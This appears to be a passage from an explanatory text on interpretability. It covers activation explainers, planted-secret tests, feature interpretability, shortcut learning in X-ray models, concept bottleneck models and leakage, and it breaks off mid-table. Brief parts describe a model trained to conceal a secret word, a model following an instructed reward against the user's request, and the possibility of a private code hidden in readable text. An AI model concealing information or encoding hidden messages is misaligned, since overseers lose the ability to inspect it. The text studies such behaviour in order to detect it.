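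If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an explainer can guess a plausible answer from the question alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to descriptions that mention Russian unprompted. But people often need an answer to a particular question. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended LatentQA with more varied training to answer many kinds of question. Later work has looked for ways to test such answers.

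One test of an explainer is to give an ordinary language model the same text and question, and count only the explainer's advantage over it. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was better than that of a model with the full text, so a test that supplies too few activations can make an explainer look too weak. But Bazzani and Mossing cite a less favourable study of several methods, including natural language autoencoders. None was better than the transcript alone for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

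Researchers can also choose questions that the text alone doesn't answer. To train better oracles, Bauer and colleagues had a language model split a chain of thought in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first. This change alone raised the oracle's score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435. Bazzani and Mossing used essays by writers with nine native languages. Qwen3-8B identified a writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essays, with almost every wording of the question. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen with only the essays, so a strong enough model could infer much of this information from the text alone.

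Researchers can test an explainer by planting a secret in a model, because they then know the right answer. In a test based on the game Taboo, they train a model to hint at a word without ever using it, then ask the explainer for the word. The oracle that Bauer and colleagues tested was right 46.6% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 94.3% when they kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, but these covered only 19.4% of the cases. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and recovered the word for most of the models tested. Planted secrets may be easier to find than the ones that matter, though, because the training makes the model represent them strongly.

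The most direct check is to change the activation and see whether the predictor's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Šekrst and Geld describe a model that was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal feature for Texas was active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted this check to their descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. In about half the attempts, the model ended the line with the new rhyme. In a second experiment, the model's instructions stated that even numbers would earn a reward,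 and it gave even numbers even though the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often.

The second result is stronger evidence, because the edit contained no odd numbers for the model to copy. Šekrst and Geld accept that it shows a causal link between the activation and the choice. But they point out that the activation might represent a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs. The same edit could change the model's behaviour in all three cases.

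## What makes a learned feature interpretable and relevant to the task

An explainer can show that a predictor relies on a chest drain, but the predictor will still rely on it. Researchers can instead train the predictor to learn features that people understand and the task needs. To do this, they need ways to test for both properties. There are several tests of whether people understand a feature, though a feature can pass one and fail another. Relevance is harder to test because no calculation on the training data alone can establish it.

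### Neurons, directions and dictionary elements

Researchers disagree about what counts as a feature inside a network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list several things that go by the name, including:

- *A neuron*, which is a single number in a hidden layer.
- *A direction*, which is a weighted combination of all the numbers in a layer.
- *A dictionary element*, which is one of a long list of patterns that a second model learns. Adding up a few of these patterns approximately reproduces the layer's activations.

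Suppose a knee grader has a layer with two neurons. A bony spur adds (1, 1) to their activations, and a narrow joint gap adds (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, so its value doesn't show which one is present. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. The direction (1, 1) separates the two. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results gives 2 for a spur and 0 for a narrow gap. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that researchers turned to directions and dictionaries because so many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

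A dictionary can contain more patterns than the layer has neurons, and the same activations can then be broken down in more than one way. If the dictionary for this layer also included (1, 0), the activations (2, 0) could mean a spur and a narrow gap, or two units of (1, 0). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the general point that dictionary features are not the only way to decompose a model's activity. A readable list of features therefore does not prove that the model computes with those features.

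### Testing whether people understand a feature

The simplest test of interpretability is whether people can name the feature. Researchers show several people the inputs that activate it most, ask each person to describe the feature, and measure how well the descriptions agree.

A good description should also let someone predict when the feature will be active. Researchers often automate this test. A language model reads some texts that activate the feature, writes a description and then predicts which of a new set of texts will activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. Joshi and colleagues warn that such scores can be high even for random structure, and that a high score doesn't show that the feature affects what the model being studied does.

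To test that, researchers have to change the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes amplifying a feature while a language model writes, then amplifying random features instead and comparing the two texts. If the feature's description is right, it should fit the first text better.

Features that do well on one of these tests often do badly on another. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined features of Google's Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the words that its weights should promote. Their input score is the share of the feature's most activating words that appear on this list. Their output score measures how much more the model favours the listed words when the feature is amplified.

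One feature was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Most features in early layers had high input scores, most in late layers had high output scores, and few features scored high on both.

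Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared 90 dictionaries for three language models. They measured how well descriptions of the features predicted when the features were active, and how well the features steered the model's output. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in a random pair of dictionaries, the one with better descriptions was also better for steering about 65% of the time. When they kept only the features that changed the model's output most, the correlation disappeared.

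### The information bottleneck

People can understand a feature perfectly even if it has nothing to do with the task. A well-known mathematical definition of relevance is the *information bottleneck*, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999. Let X be the input, Y the label and Z the features that the model keeps. The aim is to choose Z to maximise

I(Z;Y) − β·I(X;Z)

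I(Z;Y) is the *mutual information* between the features Z and the label Y. It equals H(Y) − H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. It is measured in bits, and a fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty. I(X;Z) is the information the features keep about the input X, whether or not it is useful. β sets the penalty for each bit kept, so the best features predict the label and discard everything else.

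For example, suppose half the patients in a data set have pneumonia, and each chest X-ray has only three yes-or-no properties. A shadow in the lung matches the label in 80% of cases. A hospital's mark in the corner matches it in 90%, because the hospital that uses the mark treats sicker patients. A slight tilt of the image matches it in 50%, which is no better than chance. Among patients with the same label, the three properties are independent.

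If Z is the shadow, the remaining uncertainty about the label is

−0.8·log₂ 0.8 − 0.2·log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits

The shadow therefore provides 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about the label. It is present in half the images, so keeping it takes 1 bit. With β = 0.2, its score is 0.28 − 0.2 = 0.08.

| What Z keeps | I(Z;Y) | I(X;Z) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tilt | 0 | 1 | −0.20 |
| Shadow | 0.28 | 1 | 0.08 |
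| Mark | 0.53 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Shadow and mark | 0.64 | 1.83 | 0.27 |
| All three | 0.64 | 2.83 | 0.07 |

The formula correctly excludes the tilt, but the highest-scoring choice in the table keeps the mark and discards the shadow, which is the only sign of disease. No value of β makes keeping only the shadow the best choice, because the shadow incurs the same penalty as the mark and provides less information. When β is below about 0.13, the best choice is to keep both, so the mark still remains. At another hospital, where the mark is unrelated to pneumonia, keeping only the mark would score −0.20, while keeping only the shadow would still score 0.08.

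Ordinary training can favour the mark too. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) analyses two-layer networks that start with very small weights. These networks tend to learn one feature at a time, each time the one that best matches the remaining error. In the simplest case, the match is the average of the feature's value times the error. If yes is 1 and no is −1, the mark's match starts at 0.8 and the shadow's at 0.6, so the network learns the mark first. That removes much of the error and lowers the shadow's match to 0.22, so the network then learns the shadow more slowly. Large networks may not behave this simply.

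### When the hospital predicts the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this problem in real X-rays. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They scored models by how well the models ranked images with pneumonia above images without it, and a rule that used only the name of the hospital scored 0.861.

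The input didn't include the hospital's name, but a network the team trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites. The influential clues included labels marking the patient's left or right side.

The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on new images pooled from Mount Sinai and NIH. On images from one hospital at a time, where knowing the hospital can't help to rank patients, it scored only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. It scored 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, but that figure is uncertain because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

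To test whether differences in pneumonia rates were responsible, the team built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the original hospitals. When one hospital had about ten times the rate of the other, the network had a better shortcut, so its score on new images from the original hospitals rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

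### Four kinds of feature

A feature can be interpretable without being relevant, and relevant without being interpretable.

*Interpretable and relevant.* The width of the joint gap in an arthritic knee is an example.

A feature can be interpretable but spurious. A hospital's mark could pass every test of understanding, since people can name it, pick out the images that contain it and predict that adding it will raise the network's estimate of pneumonia. But the mark is not a sign of pneumonia. Because people can recognise it, they can do something about it.

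A feature can be relevant to the task even if people have no name for it. Barez and colleagues point out that networks may use coherent pieces of information that people have no words for. Joshi and colleagues cite a study in which chess grandmasters improved by learning concepts that researchers had extracted from a chess program. Removing every unnamed feature would discard useful ones like these. The bone texture in knee X-rays may be another, if it turns out to reflect the disease.

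Some learned features are neither interpretable nor relevant to the task. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The ranking scores were 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, where 0.5 is chance. A knee X-ray doesn't show what someone eats or drinks, and they traced the networks' success to several confounding factors. The problem was obvious because the task was absurd, but a network that used the same clues to grade arthritis might not arouse suspicion.

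Relevant and irrelevant features both predict the label in the training data, so that data alone can't be used to tell them apart. Relevance depends on the task. If a model only had to rank patients from the same two hospitals, and their pneumonia rates never changed, knowing the hospital would be useful. Someone therefore has to decide where the model should work and which features should still matter there, or collect data from places where the irrelevant features don't predict the label.

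Neither approach is completely reliable. A doctor might dismiss a real sign of disease because it is unfamiliar. Testing on data from a second hospital won't expose a shortcut that works at both hospitals, such as the chest drain.

### Right for the right reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made this kind of judgement part of training. A person marks the parts of an image that shouldn't matter, and the loss penalises the network for being sensitive to them:

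L = Σ over images [ −log p_y + λ₁ Σ_d ( A_d · ∂(Σₖ log pₖ)/∂x_d )² ] + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- −log p_y is the usual cross-entropy loss, where y is the correct class.
- A_d is 1 if the person marked pixel d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so unmarked pixels carry no penalty.
- The derivative measures how much the log probabilities of all the classes, added together, change when pixel d becomes slightly brighter.
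- λ₁ sets the strength of this penalty.
- The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

For example, suppose a two-class network's log-odds for pneumonia rise by 2 for each unit of brightness in a marked pixel. If the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9, brightening the pixel changes the log-probability of pneumonia at a rate of 0.2 and that of the other class at a rate of −1.8. These rates sum to −1.6, and the penalty is the square of that sum, 2.56. If the log-odds rose by only 1 per unit, the penalty would be 0.64, so training can lower the loss by making the network less sensitive to that pixel.

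Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images. The same type of network reached 96% on digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant brought accuracy on the test images back to about that level.

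Choosing λ₁ is difficult because held-out images from the same source contain the same shortcut, so selecting λ₁ for accuracy on them would make the penalty too weak. Ross and colleagues suggest increasing λ₁ until the penalty and the cross-entropy loss are about equal. If λ₁ is much too large, the network does no better than guessing.

Their second method works without anyone marking the images. It trains one network, marks the pixels to which that network is most sensitive, and trains another to avoid relying on them. After several rounds, an expert can choose the network whose explanations make the most sense. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already reached normal accuracy, although some later ones started using the squares again.

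In medical versions, doctors usually mark where the disease is. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) penalises the share of the evidence that falls outside a doctor's box. It doesn't require the evidence to fill the box, since that would teach the network to rely on healthy tissue inside it. Software can draw the regions with less effort, but *From Attribution to Action* (2025) found that automatic masks can be imprecise and may make the model worse. Even a perfect region specifies only where the evidence is. For example, a box around the knee joint doesn't specify whether the network should use the joint gap or the texture of the bone. Training on named concepts can specify this.

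### Whether the model changes or only its explanations

Ross and colleagues reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model behaves, constraining the explanation should also constrain the behaviour. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. A network's output might hardly change when a hospital's mark becomes slightly brighter, but change substantially when the mark is removed. Training could then reduce the penalty while the network still relies on the mark.

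The experiment with grey squares largely resolves this worry for that task, because accuracy recovered when the shades were random. Many results are less informative. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) reports that a penalty left validation accuracy about the same and concentrated the heat maps more on the regions experts had marked. A network that still used a shortcut could produce both results.

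In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained networks to classify pictures of clothing placed on photographic backgrounds. The training images also contained a clue to the right answer: a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole image. The clue was correct 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. They then tested the networks on images with random clues.

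Two of the methods penalised explanations, either for highlighting pixels outside the clothing or for failing to match its outline. These methods increased the share of the explanation that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but increased accuracy by at most 1.6. Another method used the same outlines to make extra training images in which only the clothing was visible. It increased average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points, with smaller improvements in the explanations.

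The team also showed the networks the clothing alone and the clue alone. Training on clothing-only images most reliably made networks depend more on the clothing than on the clue, especially when the clue was a square or a strongly correlated background. It worked less well for the tint, which also colours the clothing and so remains when the background is removed.

Better behaviour didn't guarantee more faithful explanations either. In one case, Dembinsky and colleagues combined all their methods on images where the corner square indicated the correct class 95% of the time. The network became more accurate and relied more on the clothing, and its heat maps shifted towards the clothing too. But the maps became worse at identifying which pixels affected its answers. The researchers think the explanations shifted further towards the clothing than the network's behaviour did. An ordinary network's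 heat map can be more faithful because it highlights the square, which that network relies on.

The newer penalties may have helped less than in the 2017 experiment partly because they depend on how the gradient is distributed across the image, whereas Ross and colleagues penalised its size in the marked area. A network can therefore reduce the newer penalties by becoming more sensitive to the clothing without becoming less sensitive to the clue. Some were also up to 100 times smaller than the classification loss, although the team found that stronger penalties made little further difference to the explanations. Nobody has compared the two kinds of penalty on the same images.

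The reported accuracy gains are probably somewhat optimistic because, for each method, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength that gave the highest accuracy on the test images with random clues. A hospital whose X-rays all contain the same shortcut would have to get such images from somewhere else.

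## Training on named concepts

Labels for individual findings can guide a network towards particular evidence, not just a region of the image. A *concept bottleneck model* computes its answer only from its estimates of named concepts, such as narrowing and spurs in the knee grader. Ordinary neural networks had overtaken early versions of this idea in accuracy, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* revived it in 2020 with a simple way to turn almost any modern network into a bottleneck model.

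One hidden layer consists of one score per concept, and an extra loss measures how far each score is from the concept's label. Someone has to label the concepts in the training images, but the finished model estimates them without labels.

### Training the two steps

Call the step from the image to the concept scores g, and the step from the scores to the answer f. For an image x with concept labels c and correct answer y, the model's answer is f(g(x)). If L_C is the loss for the concept scores and L_Y is the loss for the answer, researchers can train the two steps in three ways:

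- *Independently.* Training adjusts g to minimise L_C(g(x), c) and f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y). The second step learns from the true concepts and receives g's scores only when the model is in use.
- *Sequentially.* Training adjusts g in the same way first, then adjusts f to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y). This lets f adapt to g's mistakes.
- *Jointly.* Training adjusts both steps at once to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c).

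In joint training, λ sets how much weight the concept loss gets. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary network whose scores need not match any concept. If λ is very large, the result is much the same as with sequential training.

### Correcting a concept

A user who disagrees with one of the scores can replace it and have the model recompute its answer. Researchers call this an *intervention*.

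Suppose a model scores narrowing and spurs from 0 to 3 and computes

grade = 0.7 × narrowing + 0.6 × spurs

For one X-ray, the model scores both findings 2, which gives 2.6, or grade 3 after rounding. A doctor sees that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image and changes the spur score to 0. The model then computes 1.4, which rounds to grade 1. The doctor corrected the grade without knowing how the network processes pixels, and learned that the model would not have predicted grade 3 without the spur.

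An intervention changes the model's estimate of swelling, not the knee itself, so correcting a wrong swelling score could make the predicted arthritis grade more accurate even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

### The first results

The 2020 experiments used about 36,000 knee X-rays with ten concepts that radiologists had scored, and about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The knee grades ran from 0 to 3 because the team merged the two lowest grades. The table gives the root mean square error for knees, which is roughly the typical error measured in grades, and the share of birds that each model misclassified.

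| Model | Knee grade error | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy on knee X-rays, which makes sense because doctors define the Kellgren–Lawrence grade by findings like the ones on the concept list. A sequential model trained on a quarter of the data also did about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. All three bottleneck models made more mistakes than the ordinary network on birds, where attributes like wing colour don't define a species in the same way.

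Training on the concepts also worked better than looking for them afterwards. When the team read the bird concepts from the ordinary network's hidden layers, using a linear formula for each one, about 9% of the readings were wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models.

Training on named concepts can also make a model rely less on shortcuts such as the background of a photo. The team pasted each bird onto a new background, giving each species its own kind of place in training, and then shuffled the places for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept like black wings, so it appears against many backgrounds in training and is less closely tied to any one of them. The improvement depends on the choice of concepts, though, and an error rate near 50% suggests that the backgrounds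 still caused many mistakes.

To test interventions, the team replaced the models' concept scores with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others with no corrections, but it did best when the team corrected all ten concepts, because its second step had learned from true concepts. In a joint model with λ set to only 0.01, the scores matched the concepts less well, and correcting them made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

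These tests probably overstate how much a real user could help. The corrections came from stored labels, so they left out most of the mistakes people would make. The bird labels were also unusually clean, because the team had used majority votes to give every bird of a species the same attributes.

### How a score can carry more than its concept

A concept score is usually a decimal number, so it can carry information beyond the named concept to the final prediction. This extra information is called *leakage*.

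Suppose a network predicts whether an arthritic knee will get worse within five years. Half of the knees with spurs will, and only the texture of the bone, which is not on the concept list, shows which half. The network gives a spur a probability of 0.81 if the knee has this texture and 0.80 if it doesn't. A doctor would read both scores as "probably a spur". But the second step can compute

log-odds of getting worse = 1,000 × (spur score − 0.805)

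A score of 0.81 gives a logit of 5, or a probability of 99.3%, while a score of 0.80 gives a logit of −5, or a probability of 0.7%. The prediction is almost perfect, but it depends entirely on a difference of 0.01 that people would be unlikely to question.

The concept loss barely discourages this leakage. For a knee with a spur, a score of 0.80 gives a concept loss of −log 0.80 = 0.22, and a score of 0.81 gives −log 0.81 = 0.21. Leakage reduces the loss for the answer much more, from 0.69 (a 50% guess) to less than 0.01. It resembles the encoding that a selector can learn, except that the extra information is in the value of a score instead of the choice of features.

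Joint training rewards the network for creating such a difference. Sequential training doesn't, but if the first step leaves a trace of the texture in its scores, the second step can learn to use it. In independent training, the second step learns only from labels of 0 and 1, so it can't learn what 0.80 and 0.81 stand for. The independent model's result on knees is therefore the best evidence that the named findings were enough for that task. On birds, the joint model's advantage of about four percentage points over the other bottlenecks may come partly from leakage.

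Leakage can make a correct intervention produce a wrong prediction. If a doctor confirms that the knee has a spur and enters a score of 1, the log-odds jump to 195 and the model predicts with near certainty that the knee will get worse, although half of the knees with spurs do not. Entering a more typical score may not help. For the sequential and joint bird models, the 2020 team marked a concept as present by entering the 95th percentile of its values in training. In the knee example, if half the knees have spurs, the 95th percentile is 0.81, and the model still predicts that every knee with a spur will get worse.

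Researchers can prevent this by rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the second step. Rounding removes the difference between 0.80 and 0.81, so the model loses the accuracy that depended on it.

### Minimal bottlenecks

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage comes from how researchers train these models. The concept loss requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't require it to exclude other information. In the worst case, the score for one concept could encode the entire image and the concept loss would still be perfect.

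Their remedy applies the idea of the information bottleneck to each score separately. A *minimal concept bottleneck model* has to be able to predict the score from the concept label as well as the label from the score. For a yes-or-no concept, this adds a penalty to the loss for each score z:

γ · (z − t)², where t is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty, and z can be any number instead of a probability. The penalty pushes the scores of all knees with spurs towards the same value, whatever the texture of the bone. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. Probabilities of 0.80 and 0.81 correspond to log-odds of about 1.39 and 1.45, so the noise would hide the difference almost completely. The network could overcome the noise by moving the two scores further apart, but this would increase the penalty.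 Interventions also become simpler, because a user can mark a concept as present by entering 3.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties off the concept list and checked how much the scores revealed about them. Let N be one of these properties, C the true concept labels and Z the scores. The *uncertainty reduction ratio* is

[H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)] / H(N)

where H is uncertainty in bits. For example, suppose the uncertainty about N is 1 bit, which falls to 0.9 bits given the concept labels and to 0.6 given the labels and the scores. The ratio is then 30%. Subtracting what the labels reveal matters because some concepts are naturally related to N, and a score shouldn't count as leaking for carrying its own concept. In practice, the team estimated the two uncertainties by training one classifier to predict N from the labels and another to predict it from the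 labels and scores together.

The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with a minimal one at the strongest of three penalties. Leakage is the average ratio for withheld properties related to the task.

| Data set | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (computer-drawn objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
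| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The clearest case is Shapes3D, where the task was to name an object's shape and the concepts covered only its colour and size, which reveal very little about shape. Yet the ordinary bottleneck model was right every time, so its "colour" and "size" scores must have contained information about the shape. Two variants that pass on only yes-or-no values were right 29.7% of the time, about the same as the minimal model.

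Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy should not count against their method, because it shows that the predictions rely less on information outside the concepts. This is fair if the aim is predictions that people can explain by the concepts. A hospital would still have to choose between a less accurate model and one whose predictions are partly unexplained, or find the missing concepts.

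The method worked much less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, even the strongest penalty removed about a twentieth of the measured leakage, and on birds the reduction was about as large as the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage is still difficult for varied images.

The ratio can also miss leakage. With the weakest penalty, it fell to 2.5% on Shapes3D, but the model still named every shape correctly. The ratio was measuring traces of the floor and wall colours, while the shape was leaking almost completely. The ratio can also overstate leakage, because it counts information in the scores whether or not the final step can use it. One of the two variants that pass on only yes-or-no values had a ratio of 18.4% but could not name most of the shapes.

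Some leaked information is irrelevant to the task. An object's orientation did not help identify its shape, but the ordinary bottleneck model's scores still reduced uncertainty about orientation by 20.6%. The minimal model's scores did not reduce it at all, even with the weakest penalty, because keeping this information did not help the network with the task.

Outside an experiment, developers can't calculate the ratio for unlabelled properties. Almudévar and colleagues therefore looked for substitutes that need only the concept labels and the scores. One substitute measures how similar the pattern of scores is to the pattern of labels. Its rank correlation with leakage was between 0.71 and 0.95 in absolute value, depending on the data set. Developers could use it to choose γ, but these correlations come from comparing only a few models.

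The intervention results mostly support the theory. In the ordinary bottleneck model, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error. Minimal models with weak or medium penalties generally improved the most, especially when the team corrected only some of the concepts. On the animal photographs, where little information had leaked in the first place, all the models responded almost identically to corrections.

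### Concepts that nobody labelled

Radiologists had already scored the findings on the knee X-rays, but most data sets have no such labels, and adding them by hand is expensive. Researchers have therefore used language models to list concepts. Label-free CBM, for example, gets concepts related to each class from GPT-3 or from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. It then connects them with the images using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image.

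Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024), in *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, compared the accuracy of both versions with an ordinary network that had the same kind of image encoder:

| Task | Ordinary network | Concepts from ConceptNet | Concepts from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 77.9% | 15.4% | 44.5% |
| Bird species | 83.5% | 17.7% | 77.7% |
| Car models | 90.1% | 15.3% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet | 65.2% | 60.1% | 64.3% |

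The loss of accuracy was small on ImageNet, whose classes are mostly everyday objects and animals, and very large on aircraft. Yamaguchi and Nishida suspect that the lists contained too few concepts to tell similar aircraft apart. Knowing that something has wings and an engine doesn't help to distinguish two versions of the same airliner. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a current language model could presumably suggest more useful details, but a person or model would still have to recognise them in a photograph.

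A longer list of concepts isn't always better, because many concepts appear in only a few images, which makes them hard to learn, and people can't follow an explanation with hundreds of parts. These methods therefore usually discard concepts that don't match the training images well.

A generated concept can also describe the class instead of the picture. For a photograph of a lynx, the top concepts were "feline", "long, sharp claws" and "mau", a breed of domestic cat. Lynxes have long, sharp claws even when a photograph doesn't show them. If the model recognises the lynx by its ears and then outputs "long, sharp claws" because lynxes have them, the concept is a result of the classification rather than a reason for it. A user who corrected the claws score would then not be correcting anything the model had detected in the photograph.

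Measuring accuracy can't detect this problem, since leaky scores can also be accurate. The penalty of Almudévar and colleagues had little effect on CIFAR-10, the only data set in their study whose concepts came from GPT-3. Their models predicted those concepts correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 96% to 98% for concepts that people labelled in birds and other animals. The data sets differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that generated concepts are the cause.

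### When the bottleneck is a sentence

A fixed list can't include every detail that might matter. Yamaguchi and Nishida replaced it with free text in their *explanation bottleneck model*. The model describes the image in a sentence, and a classifier uses that sentence to choose the class. The system starts from BLIP, a pre-trained captioning model, so it can write fluent descriptions before training begins.

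Training adjusts the captions to help the classifier. The caption for one photograph of a California gull at first described the scene in general terms, but by the end of training it mentioned the bird's yellow beak, which helps identify the species. The only guidance came from the class labels and the original captioner, with no example captions to imitate.

The second source of guidance turned out to be essential. When Yamaguchi and Nishida trained the system only to classify correctly, the descriptions collapsed. The sentence for one bird became a long row of 2s, and the one for the lynx became the word "when" repeated over and over. To prevent this, they added a term to the loss:

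L_class − λ · log p(e | x)

L_class is the ordinary classification loss. The text e is the caption that an unmodified copy of BLIP writes for image x, and p is the probability that the model being trained gives to that caption. The loss therefore rises as the model becomes less likely to write that caption. With λ at 0.1, the sentences stayed readable and the model's accuracy on birds rose from 61.9% to 81.0%, compared with 83.5% for the ordinary network.

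A good classifier can still come with rows of 2s because the main version of the system isn't a strict bottleneck, since its classifier receives the image as well as the sentence. When the descriptions were made of random words, it still identified 44.4% of the birds, far more than the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species. The answer therefore depends heavily, but not entirely, on the sentence.

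In a stricter version, the classifier receives only the sentence. On ImageNet, this lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 18.3% with BLIP, but only from 74.4% to 73.7% with one version of LLaVA, a larger model that combines images and text. A written bottleneck can therefore reduce accuracy very little on ordinary photographs if the model writing the descriptions is good enough.

A readable sentence could still contain a private code, for instance if "small" and "little" came to stand for different species. One experiment makes this less likely: when Yamaguchi and Nishida replaced the model's sentences with descriptions written by people, who didn't know any code, accuracy on birds rose slightly, from 81.0% to 82.2%. But that test used the version that also receives the image. Training puts more pressure on the text-only version to develop a code. Paraphrasing its sentences, as Fraser-Taliente and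 colleagues did with their descriptions of activations, would be a good way to look for one.

Free text also doesn't let experts require particular concepts. A radiologist may want an answer based on ten findings, but the text might mention only some of them. An ordinary concept bottleneck scores all ten every time.

### Named concepts in a language model

A language model can also have a concept bottleneck. At each point in a text, such a model computes scores for concepts like "medical advice" or "formal tone", then computes the probabilities of possible next tokens from those scores. Ten findings may be enough to grade a knee, but people could not write a list of concepts long enough to cover everything that affects the next token in any text.

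One solution, which Almudévar and colleagues suggest as a future improvement to their method, is to add a separate channel that could hold the remaining information and keep it out of the named scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* had already pointed out that if information can go around the concepts, correcting a score no longer guarantees that the model stops using the old value, because the other channel may also contain it.

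Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a language model built this way, which the company released in February 2026. The model has 8 billion weights and learned from 1.35 trillion tokens of text. It divides its internal representation of the text into three parts:

- about 33,000 *known* concepts, which the model learned from labels
- about 100,000 *discovered* concepts, which it learned without labels
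- a residual, which holds whatever the concepts leave out

Extra loss terms push the model to use the concepts instead of the residual. The score for each possible next token is then a sum of contributions from the three parts. Anyone running the model can see how much each concept contributed to a token and raise or lower a concept without retraining.

Some discovered concepts are easy to name. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists one for British spelling, one for the word "you" in six languages and one for typing errors. But the training doesn't require a discovered concept to match anything people have a word for.

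### What passes through the concepts

On text that Guide Labs kept out of training, more than 84% of the contribution to each token came from the concepts and the rest from the residual. The company also found that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard tests. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* claims that the design forces every prediction through concepts that people can interpret.

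Its own figures don't support a claim that strong. Up to 16% of the contribution bypasses the concepts, and the other 84% includes discovered concepts as well as known ones. The share that passes through concepts named from the start must therefore be lower than 84%, possibly much lower.

A large share of the contribution can also have no influence on the choice of word. Suppose a model is choosing between two painkillers as the next word:

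| Source of the contribution | "aspirin" | "ibuprofen" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Discovered concepts | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.8 |

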